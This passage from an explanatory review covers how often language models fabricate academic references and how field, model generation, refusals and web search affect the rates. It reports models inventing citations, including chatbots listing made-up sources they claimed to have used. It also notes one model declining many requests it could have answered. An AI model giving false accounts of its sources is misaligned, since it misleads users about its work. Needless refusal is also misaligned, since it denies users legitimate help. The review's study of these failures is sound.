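Depending on the model, between 77% and 92% of the references that Naser confirmed as real were free to read, compared with about half of published papers. Models whose real references were more often free to read also tended to fabricate less (a correlation of −0.88 across the ten models, based on Naser's figures). A model may well learn a paper's details better if developers could include the full text in its training data.

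But the correlation compares models, so it can't show that fields with more open-access papers have less fabrication. Models that fabricated less also tended to cite more famous papers, with a correlation of −0.74 between median citation count and fabrication rate. Famous papers are more likely to have free copies, and reference lists repeat their details whether or not the text is free. Naser did not compare papers of similar age and citation count. Without that comparison, open access remains a plausible predictor with little direct evidence.

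### Narrow topics

Answering narrow questions often requires citing obscure papers, and Buchanan and colleagues found that GPT-4 did worst on their most specific economics topics. The mental health results are less consistent. The specialised review of binge eating disorder had a much higher fabrication rate than the general one, but for body dysmorphic disorder the general review had the higher rate. Across all six reviews, the fabrication rate was 24% for the specialised ones and 17% for the general ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

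Some of the effect may come from asking for more papers than a narrow topic has. Linardon and colleagues required at least 20 references per review. More than 100 trials had tested digital treatments for depression, but only about a dozen had tested them for binge eating disorder and even fewer for body dysmorphic disorder. GPT-4o gave 24 references on binge eating disorder, 11 of them fabricated, and only 17 on body dysmorphic disorder, four of them fabricated. Each count comes from a single answer, so the comparison is only suggestive.

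Davis and Mahmoud conclude from their 36 documents that hallucination depends on the structure of the task "rather than simply topic difficulty". Task structure and topic difficulty are hard to separate, because a model runs out of real papers sooner on a small topic. An experiment to separate them would have to vary the topic and the required number of references independently.

Tests of newer models haven't settled which features of a field predict fabrication. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* tested GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 on ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. Hallucination rates differed by topic, but because each topic had only about 30 references, the researchers describe the pattern as a hypothesis for others to test.

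### Geography

Researchers collected 3,451 references from four models using prompts about ten countries, and looked up the DOIs in Crossref. Hallucination rates exceeded 80% for prompts about lower-income countries. Naser misattributes this finding to Mugaanyi, Cai and colleagues (2024), whose *Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance and Reliability for Citations and References* did not compare countries.

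An 80% failure rate for DOIs can't show how much fabrication there is, because models often give real papers wrong DOIs. Local journals may also be less likely to register DOIs with Crossref, which would raise the failure rate for some countries even if the model named real papers. Models still plausibly know less about research on poorer countries, since much of it appears in rarely cited journals.

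By contrast, *Who Gets Cited?* reports that models' reference lists appear to favour particular countries less than researchers' own lists do. Both findings could be true, because this one concerns which real papers models choose. A better test would be to ask models about the same subject in several countries and search local databases for the references by title and author.

### Works missing from the databases

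Real works are more likely to look fabricated in poorly indexed fields, and a simple formula gives the size of the effect. Let $p$ be the true fabrication rate and $g$ the share of real works that the checker fails to find. If it never accepts a fabrication, the measured rate is

$$m = p + (1-p)\,g$$

$g$ can vary widely between fields. Rao and Callison-Burch looked up real papers with a tool based on the reference manager Zotero. It returned valid records for 96.7% of the quantum computing papers but only 49.4% of the medical ones, because it could not read many paywalled journals. If a model fabricated 20% of its references in both fields, a checker using only this tool would flag 23% of references as fabricated in quantum computing and 60% in medicine. Rao and Callison-Burch used PubMed to fill in the missing medical records.

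DOI coverage is just as uneven across fields. Only 70% of the popular AI papers in the same collection had a DOI on record, while all the popular papers in the other three fields had one. A checker that required a DOI would therefore reject 30% of these AI papers.

Judging references by DOI alone can create a false difference between disciplines. In 2023, Mugaanyi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write introductions on five biomedical topics and five in philosophy and psychology, and checked all 102 references by hand. The cited work existed for 73% of the biomedical references and 77% of the others, a difference well within chance. But the DOI was false or led elsewhere for 62% of the biomedical references and 89% of the others. Humanities journals and book publishers have been slower to adopt DOIs, so a DOI check alone would have made the humanities look much worse.

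Checking only whether DOIs work would also have missed many fabrications in the mental health audit, because about two thirds of the DOIs that GPT-4o gave for invented papers led to unrelated articles.

Naser's domain comparison may have a milder version of the coverage problem. Naser checked all the references against the same three databases, but notes that one of them, Semantic Scholar, adds coverage particularly in computer science and biomedicine, the two domains with the lowest fabrication rates. Naser does not report how many real works the checker missed in each domain, so the size of any effect is unknown.

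Gaps in indexing probably explain only a small part of the differences in Xu and colleagues' benchmark. When they checked 400 invalid references by hand, three were real but poorly indexed works. At that rate, about 1,250 of the 166,876 invalid references would be real. Even if all of them were in the digital libraries area, which had roughly 8,300 references, the share of invalid references there would fall only from 80% to about 65%. Three cases are few to extrapolate from, but a missing record also affects every model that cites the work, so poor coverage probably doesn't explain why Grok 4 and DeepSeek differ by 90 points in the same area.

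*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested 168,021 links from three models with search across 32 fields. The share of broken links ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Some of these links were to pages that had existed and later disappeared. Rao and colleagues looked for archived copies to identify them, but the archive's coverage is uneven, so a field whose pages it rarely saves could appear to have more invented links.

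The most direct way to measure index gaps is to run the checker on each field's known real references separately. Xu and colleagues' software rarely failed to match the references in real papers, but those papers came from AI and security conferences, whose literature is well indexed. The software could fail much more often in a field such as digital libraries.

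## Whether newer models fabricate less

When researchers have given an older and a newer model the same prompts, the newer one has usually fabricated a smaller share of its references. The clearest improvement was from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, both now obsolete. Later comparisons are harder to interpret because developers sell each generation in several sizes, some models search the web, and some give no answer when their confidence is low.

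### What a fair comparison needs

Comparing an older model with a newer one requires the same prompts and the same checker, because changing either can shift the fabrication rate by more than a new version does. Llama 4 Maverick, a 2025 model from Meta, had a rate of 45.8% in Xu and colleagues' benchmark. In Naser's audit, the same model's rate was 33.5% or 11.8%, depending on the match threshold. If the 45.8% had come from an older version and either of the lower rates from its successor, the difference would have looked like progress.

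The models compared should be of similar size, since comparing an old large model with a new small one mixes the effects of age and size. Most developers don't publish the sizes of their commercial models, so researchers judge size by names such as "mini". Search should be on for both models or off for both. Researchers also need to count the requests each model declined, because a model that answers only easy requests can have a lower fabrication rate.

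The date of the test matters too, and it can be long before publication. Ettien, Downing and colleagues (2026) report in *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* that they could not verify 81% of the distinct references ChatGPT gave them. Their article came out in October 2026, but they ran the tests in August and September 2024, so the result describes chatbots from two years earlier. Of the seven librarians who used ChatGPT, three recorded the version as GPT-4o mini and four recorded no specific version.

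### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

In the first week of April 2023, Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write short papers on the same 42 topics, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit on the British economy. They asked for at least five scholarly sources per paper and searched by hand for every work cited. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its 222 references, and GPT-4 fabricated 18% of its 414.

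GPT-4 fabricated fewer references per paper than GPT-3.5, even though it cited more. The average GPT-3.5 paper had 5.3 references, of which 2.9 were fabricated, while the average GPT-4 paper had 9.9, of which 1.8 were fabricated. Most of the improvement was in journal articles, where the fabrication rate fell from 73% to 18%. The rate for book chapters stayed at 70%, although the two models cited only 33 chapters between them. Among the real references, the share with a substantive error fell from 43% to 24%.

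This comparison meets most of the conditions, but it can't separate the effect of a model's age from the effect of its size. OpenAI never disclosed GPT-4's size, and in 2023 only paying subscribers could use it, so GPT-4 may have done better because it was larger.

Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, found a smaller difference. They gave July 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard the criteria that 11 systematic reviews of shoulder tendon injuries had used to select studies, and asked for matching trials for each review. A reference counted as hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong. The rates were 39.6% for GPT-3.5 (55 of 139), 28.6% for GPT-4 (34 of 119) and 91.4% for Bard (95 of 104). Bard named no papers for one of the reviews.

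Chelli and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001 for the differences among the three models, but most of the difference is due to Bard. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone, the p-value is about 0.06, and it would be higher if the test accounted for some references coming from the same answer. The researchers also tried each request with and without a minimum number of papers and kept whichever version produced more. This probably favoured padded lists, though it applied to all three models.

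Two audits described earlier compared newer models with older ones on identical questions and got different results. In radiology, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did far better than the slightly older Claude 3 Opus, even though Opus was Anthropic's largest class of model. In finance, OpenAI's o1-preview did no better than GPT-4o, which came out four months earlier.

### Two pairs of small models

Naser's audit includes two pairs of successive small models. All four answered the same prompts without search, and the same software checked their references. At the main threshold, the fabrication rate fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. At the looser threshold, which is probably more accurate, the GPT rate still fell and the Claude rate still rose, but both changes were much smaller. The table also includes two other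 models to allow comparisons by model size.

| Model | References | Rate at 80 | Rate at 65 | Recalled per prompt (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% | 7.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% | 0.9 |
| GPT-5-nano | 3,293 | 23.3% | 17.8% | 0.4 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% | 7.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% | 6.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8,952 | 49.4% | 18.0% | 9.8 |
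| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 33.5% | 11.8% | 8.4 |

The last column matters because the totals mix references recalled from memory with references picked from a supplied list. Each model gave 1,515 answers, of which 303 were to control prompts, 606 to prompts asking for papers from memory, and 606 to prompts asking it to pick five papers from a list. The list prompts would produce 3,030 references, so subtracting 3,030 from each model's total gives an estimate of how many it recalled. For most of the models, this is close to eight papers per recall prompt, the number requested, which suggests that the estimate is about right.

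Subtracting the papers that GPT-5-mini picked from lists leaves only about 525 recalled references in 606 answers. Even if a fifth of the papers picked from lists were missing from the data, the model would have recalled only about two papers per prompt. Its low overall fabrication rate therefore mostly reflects how well it copied papers from a list.

It is unclear how often GPT-5-mini fabricated references when it relied on memory. The software failed to confirm 406 of the model's references at the main threshold. If these were mostly supplied papers that the software couldn't match, the model fabricated very little. If all 406 came from memory, it fabricated about 77% of the references it produced from memory, and the same calculation for GPT-4o-mini gives 74%. The GPT-5 models may have cited only when confident, as Naser suggests, or they could have returned empty answers or used a format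 that the software missed. The drop from 45.3% to 11.4% is therefore not good evidence that GPT-5-mini remembers papers better than its predecessor.

The increase for Claude Haiku is more convincing. Haiku 4.5 recalled somewhat fewer papers than Haiku 3.5, so supplied papers made up more of its total. That should have lowered its overall rate, but the rate rose. Naser considers three explanations: Anthropic may have trained the newer model to be more cautious in ways that backfired, changed its training data, or not tested citations during development. There is no way to tell from the audit which of these is right.

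The newer model may also have tried to cite less famous papers. Its confirmed references had a median citation count of 362, compared with 743 for Haiku 3.5. Models make more errors on obscure papers, so a model that tries to cite more of them could fabricate more often even if its recall of any given paper is no worse.

Neither pair provides much evidence about the strongest models. Naser left out the largest systems, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus, along with models specialised for reasoning.

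Chen and colleagues found a similar result to that of the Haiku pair. They tested nine models, including two from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-32B and the newer Qwen3-30B, and the older Qwen model was the most accurate of the nine. But the two are less alike in size than their names suggest, because Qwen3-30B uses only about a tenth of its parameters for each token.

### Larger models of the same generation

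Comparing models of different sizes within one generation avoids confusing the effect of size with that of age. In Naser's audit, the larger Llama 4 Maverick had a lower fabrication rate than Llama 4 Scout at both thresholds. The two wrote similar numbers of references, so supplied papers can't explain much of the gap. GPT-5-mini also had a lower rate than the smaller GPT-5-nano, but both recalled so few papers that the comparison is weak.

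*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) describes a much broader test, in which 38 models each had to give ten references on each of 24 topics. The main analysis fitted an S-shaped curve to the results of 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Recall improved with model size and with how common the topic was. This makes sense if a larger model can store more facts that are rarely repeated. The effect of size also fits Topaz and colleagues' audit, in which the very small Ministral 3B was the worst of 26 models.

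The models in that test almost never declined, producing 8,913 of the 9,120 references requested. GPT-5 Nano refused on only one topic, biometric voter registration. In Naser's audit, by contrast, GPT-5 Nano seems to have recalled less than one paper for every two prompts, possibly because the prompt told models to cite only papers they were confident existed.

A newer model can look better simply because it is larger. Size can also hide progress if a developer replaces a large model with a smaller one that performs about as well.

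### GPT-5 at 51% and at 7%

Two audits of GPT-5 reported very different rates of invalid or fabricated references. Xu and colleagues classed 50.9% of its 28,366 computer science references as invalid. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (Bernstein, Bol and colleagues, 2026) found that the model had fabricated 7.1% of 2,736 references in orthopaedics.

Bernstein and colleagues turned 70 recommendations from American clinical guidelines into questions. In February and March 2026, five medical students each asked ChatGPT all 70 questions, using separate paid accounts, and requested references. Each student then checked the references they received against PubMed records.

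Web search was available in these conversations, and ChatGPT could start it automatically. The researchers did not control or record when it did, and they had no comparison with search switched off. Their 7.1% is therefore a rate for ChatGPT in ordinary use, with an unknown amount of searching, and does not measure how well GPT-5 recalls references from memory.

The 50.9% figure combines two settings. GPT-5's rate was 42.5% without search and 59.0% when Xu and colleagues turned on both search and step-by-step reasoning. Because they turned on both at once, through the same third-party service they used to test models as judges, the increase doesn't show that search made GPT-5 worse.

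A third audit, *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5.3, a later model in the same series, in March 2026. With search switched off, the researchers asked it for ten references from 2020 or later on each of ten topics in neurocritical care.

| Subject | Model | Web search | References per answer | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | GPT-5 | on, with reasoning | exactly 10, 20 or 30 | 59.0% |
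| Computer science | GPT-5 | off | exactly 10, 20 or 30 | 42.5% |
| Neurocritical care | GPT-5.3 | off | exactly 10 | 27% |
| Orthopaedics | GPT-5 | available, use not recorded | 3 to 18, chosen by ChatGPT | 7.1% |

Several differences could have lowered the orthopaedic rate. ChatGPT could search, could stop after a few references, and was answering questions whose evidence guideline committees had already reviewed. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, asked for a fixed number of papers, sometimes related to an obscure example. No study has varied these factors one at a time for GPT-5, so their separate effects are unknown.

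The definitions differ too. The students recorded a wrong title in 30.7% of references, and some of these titles blended two similarly named studies. Xu and colleagues, who compared only titles, would have counted many of these as invalid. Bernstein and colleagues classed studies missing from PubMed as fabricated, so they may have counted some real ones as fabricated.

The orthopaedic result looks much worse when metadata errors are counted. 49.3% of the references were correct in all seven details checked, which included the volume, pages and PubMed number. The most common error was in the PubMed number, at 37.3%. Every reference was fully correct in 28 of the 350 answers. Only one student checked each reference, so some classification errors may have gone unnoticed.

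An earlier orthopaedic study makes it doubtful that a newer model explains the low rate. McCavitt and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on one of the same guidelines and found a fabrication rate of 7.9% across 2,556 references. Bernstein and colleagues warn against treating the drop to 7.1% as an improvement, because the two studies used different prompts, guidelines, accounts and search conditions. Still, the similar results suggest that questions of this kind can produce low rates even with an older, smaller model.

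### Models released in 2026

Topaz and colleagues give the most direct evidence on newer models, though only for biomedical references written without search. Five of their 26 models came out in 2026. Together they fabricated a reference in 35.3% of their responses, compared with 55.4% for all 26. If each model gave a similar number of responses, the 21 older ones had a combined rate of about 60%.

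The difference is large for similar requests, but the two groups are not matched. The older group may have included more small models. Refusals also count as responses, so a newer model that often declined would lower its group's rate. Even among the five newest models, only 31.8% of responses were correct in every bibliographic field checked.

In the neurocritical care audit, the newest model, GPT-5.3, fabricated 27 of its 100 references, while DeepSeek-V3, whose first version dates from late 2024, fabricated eight. Grok-4, from 2025, fabricated 50. The researchers' interval for the ratio between GPT-5.3 and DeepSeek-V3 runs from 1.5 to 7.5, so the difference is unlikely to be chance, but its size is very uncertain. A model's developer seems to matter at least as much as its release date.

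All these tests took place before autumn 2026, so they don't cover Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, offers some indirect evidence on late-2026 models. Its AA-Omniscience test asks factual questions and records how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

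These rates cover only the questions that a model doesn't get right, so they are not rates of false answers across all questions. Suppose one model answers 90% of questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest, while another answers 45% correctly and guesses on 11% of the rest. Both give false answers to about 6% of all questions. The test also doesn't involve producing reference lists. Its results suggest that some leading models still guess readily, but they can't be converted into a fabrication rate.

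### Declining to give a reference

Refusals can change a comparison between models. If a model declines a share $a$ of requests for a single reference and fabricates a share $f$ of those it answers, its rate per request is

$$r = (1-a)\,f$$

In Topaz and colleagues' audit, Claude Opus 4.8's fabrication rate per request was (1 − 0.521) × 21.3%, or about 10.2%. It did better than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 (13.0%) per request but worse per answer. A user deciding whether to trust a reference needs the rate per answer, while someone estimating how many fabrications a model will produce needs the rate per request.

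Neither rate measures how many correct answers were lost to refusals. Opus 4.8 named a real work in only about 38% of its responses. Sonnet 4.5 did so more than twice as often, with a fabrication rate just under three percentage points higher. Opus 4.8 therefore probably refused many requests it could have answered correctly, although the two models didn't answer exactly the same set of passages.

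The same model can behave very differently when the request changes. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2*, Uçar, Bostan and colleagues (2026) put 20 patients' questions about the skin condition rosacea to three chatbots in December 2025, with search off. After each answer, they asked the chatbot for full citations to the external references it had used.

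Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had rarely declined in the biomedical audit, gave no specific references for 14 of the 20 questions. Its other six answers cited 43 sources in total, and only one of those answers contained a fabrication. ChatGPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 gave references every time. Fabrications made up to 50% of the references in a single ChatGPT-5.2 answer and up to 58.3% in a single DeepSeek-V3.2 answer. Search was off and the chatbots had looked nothing up, so the accurate reply was that they had used no references. Sonnet 4.5 may have declined more often here because it was asked what it had used, whereas Topaz and colleagues asked it to fill a gap in a passage.

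Many audits, such as the one by Xu and colleagues, give models little opportunity to decline. In the neurocritical care audit, the prompt told models not to fabricate but still required exactly ten references. Such tests measure how models behave when they have to answer, so they can underrate a model that would otherwise have said it didn't know.

A model can also show uncertainty by leaving out part of a reference. In the neurocritical care audit, 54% of the fabricated references had no DOI or PubMed number, compared with 26% of the other references. GPT-5.3 and Grok-4 accounted for this pattern, while DeepSeek-V3 supplied an identifier for all eight of its fabrications. A missing identifier is a reason to check a reference, but nearly half of the fabrications had an identifier, and three of these led to real papers.

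Some newer models cite more, even without search. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), a paper on research-level mathematics, compares four 2025 models, including DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, with their 2026 successors, including DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. The number of fabricated references per answer rose in all four pairs, and several-fold in three. The fabrication rate did not rise in every pair, but the newer models gave so many more references that users would still see more false ones.

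The paper's tentative explanation is that developers now train models with search tools and reward them for citing what they find. When researchers switch search off, a model may keep citing as it was trained to and invent the references it would normally look up. The paper doesn't test this explanation. If it is right, tests without search would overstate how often newer models fabricate in ordinary use, where search is usually available.

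## Whether search tools stop fabrication

Most of the rates so far come from models writing references from memory, but many people now use chatbots that can search the web. Fabrication rates for these systems vary widely. In a 2026 test, three medical writing models fabricated fewer than one reference in 500. A year earlier, GPT-4o with web search invented at least a third of its economics references.

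### From a query to a reference

Suppose a user asks how to prevent delirium in intensive care. The model writes a query, and software sends it to a search engine or a database of papers, which returns records, typically with a title, a link and a short extract. The software adds these records to the model's input, and the model picks the useful ones, sometimes opening the pages. It then writes an answer and attaches references.

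After a search, systems can produce the reference in two ways. In some systems, the model writes only a record's number, and software prints the stored title, authors and link. In others, the model writes the whole reference itself, one token at a time. The retrieved record makes correct details much more likely, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will copy them.

Search tools would stop a model from fabricating references if every reference came from the record of a real work. For this to happen, the model has to search, the records have to describe real works, and the model has to copy their details correctly and not add references from memory.

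*OpenScholar* describes a system of this kind, which answers questions using passages from 45 million open-access papers. In the same tests, models without retrieval fabricated most of the papers they cited. In biomedicine, Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model from Meta, cited about seven papers per answer but only about one real paper for every four answers.

Asai, He and colleagues published the final version in *Nature* in February 2026. Nature Asia's summary of the article (2026) gives a fabrication rate of 78% to 90% for GPT-4o and describes OpenScholar's citation accuracy as similar to that of human experts. These measures differ, since a citation to a real work can still be inaccurate. The result is still good evidence that retrieval from a fixed collection of papers can work, but general chatbots search the open web, where more can go wrong.

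### Whether the model searched

In Xu and colleagues' benchmark, search seems to make no difference. Across their 13 models, an average of 52.65% of references were invalid with search off and 54.78% with it on. Nine of the models changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-5 and a small ByteDance model got worse by 16 and 19 points respectively, while Baidu's ERNIE improved by almost eight. Excluding GPT-5 and the ByteDance model, the average fell by 0.7 points when search was turned on.

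The changes may have been small because most of the models hardly searched. The third-party service that Xu and colleagues used may not have activated each developer's own search tools. Their prompt was also unlikely to trigger searches, since it asked for references "based on your knowledge" of a field and allowed no other text.

The large changes are also hard to interpret, because the setting that turned on search also turned on step-by-step reasoning. In addition, the ByteDance model produced usable output less than half the time, and its totals imply that only about 15% of its usable references came from the search condition. The benchmark therefore shows that turning on a search option may have no effect, but it can't show what happens when a model does search.

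Rao and Callison-Burch used each developer's own search tool and recorded whether the model called it. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash searched for 97.4% of the papers they were asked about. GPT-5 skipped the search for about 12% of the popular papers, presumably because its training data covered them. It got 85% of the details right when it skipped the search, compared with 92% for popular papers overall.

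### Records that are not papers

A web search can return pages that are not publications. *Peer-reviewed by human experts* describes a language model's review of cross-education, in which training one limb also strengthens the other. Two of the review's 62 citations led only to topic pages on Science.gov, a US government search site, so the human reviewers couldn't identify the cited articles. The model also listed some papers as two separate works, once from the journal's website and once from an open archive.

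Neither problem is a fabrication, since the pages exist, but both make a reference list look better supported than it is. The model also mostly cited sources it could open, with 52 of the 62 citations going to open-access sources. Some citations were to preprints that differed meaningfully from the published articles.

### Copying the details

Rao and Callison-Burch's test mainly measures copying, because the models already had each paper's title and first author. The models had to return an entry in BibTeX, a structured format that reference software uses. They got 83.6% of the details right, but only 50.9% of the entries were right in every detail.

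Most of the errors would not stop a reader from finding the paper. Of the details checked, 10.1% were missing, 3.5% were partly right, 1.8% were invented, and 1.0% came from another paper or the wrong version. Only 14 of the 2,793 entries had three or more of these substituted details. DOIs were correct 75.5% of the time and page numbers 77.5%.

The 91% score for authors is generous because it required only the first author's surname, which was already in the prompt. Requiring every surname lowered accuracy from 90.7% to 79.6%. Many of the additional failures were shortened author lists or differences in how a name was written, but in about 70 entries most of the surnames were different. Some of those might count as fabrications under Denny and colleagues' rule.

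Gemini 3 Flash was more accurate than GPT-5 even though it consulted fewer sources. It got 88.9% of the details right with a median of eight sources per entry, while GPT-5 got 81.4% right with a median of 50. The gap was much wider on papers from 2025 and 2026, where Gemini got 83.4% right and GPT-5 got 56.9%. The developers' tools don't show whether a model took a detail from a page or from memory, so the researchers couldn't establish where the errors arose.

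Wrong identifiers were also the main problem in a larger medical test. In a 2026 medRxiv preprint, Shin, Lee and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash write 270 cardiology reviews with web search on, then checked all 8,050 references against PubMed. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) reports problems in 11.5% of GPT-5.5's references, 29.2% of Claude's and 29.6% of Gemini's.

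Only 0.6% of the errors were pure fabrications, which amounts to between 6 and 14 of the 8,050 references, or less than 0.2%. Another 77% of the errors were PubMed IDs that led to a different article.

A reference whose number leads to the wrong article doesn't necessarily misrepresent its source. If the title and authors are right, the reference has a metadata error, and the paper it names may still support the claim. Yesil Science nonetheless calls these references misattributions and describes the new threat as real papers cited for claims that don't appear in them.

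Search might help most on obscure topics, which models have learned least about. Yesil Science concludes that popular topics were as prone to errors as niche ones, because the difference between topics with many and few publications was not statistically significant (p = 0.052). But that result neither establishes a difference nor rules one out.

### References added from memory

Links can show whether a model is using its search results, because a search engine normally returns addresses of pages that exist or used to. Rao and colleagues examined ten systems' answers to 100 research questions in English and Chinese. Two of the systems were deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. As in their comparison of fields, they looked for archived copies of dead links and counted a link as invented if they found none. The table shows five of the ten systems.

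| System | Links | Dead | Dead, with no archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

In Rao and colleagues' data, Google's deep research agent did much worse than the same company's model with ordinary search. Around 15 of the roughly 113 links in each of the agent's reports were apparently invented, compared with fewer than one per answer for Gemini 2.5 Pro with search. Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent more links than the other eight systems, with combined rates of 10.7% and 4.8%. However, nearly three quarters of the agents' links came from Google's agent, and OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than the average for ordinary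 search.

Four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o, produced about 109 dead links in total, and the archive had no copy of any of them. If the models had been copying from a slightly outdated search index, some of the pages should have existed once. Rao and colleagues suggest that these models wrote addresses without relying on search results, and that Gemini's agent may have blended the addresses of several pages it had read. They couldn't test either explanation without access to the systems.

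Gaps in the archive inflate these rates, although the researchers call them lower bounds. More importantly, whether a link works does not show whether the cited paper exists, because a model can give a real paper a false address or a nonexistent paper a working one. Many of the links were probably not for papers at all.

Models can also fall back on memory when asked for long lists. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* tested ChatGPT-5 and several literature search tools on four cardiology topics. No tool fabricated references in lists of up to ten. When the researchers asked for longer lists of clinical studies, ChatGPT-5 fabricated ten references (17%), all of them after the eleventh in a list. Nine were on a broad, emerging topic for which the researchers had asked for 22 articles. ChatGPT-5 most likely ran out of suitable papers and kept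 adding references, as GPT-4o may have done without search when asked for 20 references on a narrow mental health topic.

Tools limited to a medical collection seem to fabricate fewer references. In Ettien and colleagues' 2024 tests, every tool fabricated references except OpenEvidence, a medical search assistant. Even Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, fabricated some. Ettien and colleagues think OpenEvidence may find references with the search functions of medical collections rather than having a model write them.

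*Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* found the same pattern in questions about surgery for a birth defect of the urethra. Two reviewers could verify all 47 of OpenEvidence's references, while DeepSeek fabricated 13 of 39 and ChatGPT-4o fabricated 5 of 33. Because they checked only 47 references from OpenEvidence, its true fabrication rate could be several percent.

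Gemini 2.5 Pro also fabricated nothing in that study, but 34 of its 40 references mentioned a guideline without identifying the document. DeepSeek and ChatGPT-4o also gave many references of this kind. Among their other references, DeepSeek fabricated 13 of 19 and ChatGPT-4o fabricated 5 of 12. A vague reference can't be shown to be false, so a system can lower its fabrication rate by being less specific.

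The next table separates the types of failure these studies measured in systems with search. The studies used different questions and models, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

| Failure | Test | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Link is dead | Rao and colleagues | 5.4% to 18.5% of links |
| Link is dead and has no archived copy | Rao and colleagues | 3.0% to 13.3% of links |
| A detail is wrong or missing | Rao and Callison-Burch | 49.1% of references |
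| PubMed number leads to another article | Shin and colleagues | roughly 9% to 23% of references |
| Work does not exist | Shin and colleagues | under 0.2% of references |
| Work does not exist, lists of up to ten | Cardiology search tools | none found |
| Work does not exist, longer lists | ChatGPT-5 in cardiology | 17% of references |

A headline about "citation errors" could refer to any row. With search, the rates of citations to nonexistent works are mostly far lower than the rates without search in earlier sections, but wrong details are still common.

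### Real papers that do not support the claim

A common worry is that search replaces fabricated references with unsupported citations, which are harder to spot. Some of that shift is simple arithmetic. Let $f$ be the share of references that are fabricated and $u$ the share of the real ones that do not support the claim. The share of all references that are real but unsupported is

$$(1-f)\,u$$

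Suppose that without search half the references are fabricated and 20% of the real ones are unsupported. Then 10% of all references are unsupported, which is one in six of the bad ones. If search cuts fabrication to 1% and 20% of real references are still unsupported, about 20% of all references are unsupported, and they make up 95% of the bad ones. The unsupported share doubles only because twice as many references are real. The share of references that are both real and supported rises from 40% to 79%.

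The worry is justified only if search raises $u$, and measuring that requires reading the papers that models cite with and without search. Few studies have checked both existence and support in even one of these conditions. Wagner and Ertl-Wagner's early radiology audit did so for ChatGPT without search, and 62% of the references they could find lacked the information needed to answer the question. Unsupported citations were therefore already common when models worked without search.

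For deep research agents, the closest evidence comes from the benchmark whose answers Rao and colleagues used. They report that its creators measured citation accuracy (whether the source supports the claim) at 78% to 94% across systems, assuming the links worked. So 6% to 22% of citations were unsupported, compared with 3% to 13% of links that were apparently invented. The two ranges may not cover exactly the same systems, but they suggest that agents misused real sources at least as often as they invented them.

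Older search systems did worse. Rao and colleagues also cite a 2023 audit of AI search engines by Liu, Zhang and Liang, in which citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences. That figure isn't a value of $u$, because it counts sentences rather than references, and a sentence with no citation would also count as unsupported.

The cardiology comparison shows that a search tool can invent no articles and still return mostly irrelevant ones. Neither ChatGPT-5 nor Scite, a literature search tool, invented any articles in the main test, but three specialists judged 90% of ChatGPT-5's articles relevant and only 20% of Scite's. A relevant article may not support the claim it is cited for, but an article on the wrong subject rarely does. The legal research tools described earlier had the same weakness, citing real cases for claims the cases did not support.

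None of these studies compared $u$ with and without search on the same questions, so it is unknown whether search makes any given real reference less trustworthy. The evidence supports only the conclusion that, once a system searches, unsupported citations make up most of what a bibliographic check can't catch, and there are probably more of them. Bernstein and colleagues therefore point out that their figure for ChatGPT-5, 49% of references correct in every detail, is an upper limit on how many were usable.

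### Looking references up afterwards

A system can also check its references after writing them. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links and let them replace any that failed, over several rounds if necessary. Rao and Callison-Burch took a similar approach to bibliographic details with clibib, which fetches the record for a given DOI, link or title from databases such as Crossref and PubMed.

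| Error | Models | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken link | GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Broken link | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Broken link | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |
| Wrong or missing detail, lookup during writing | GPT-5 | 53.9% | 30.8% |
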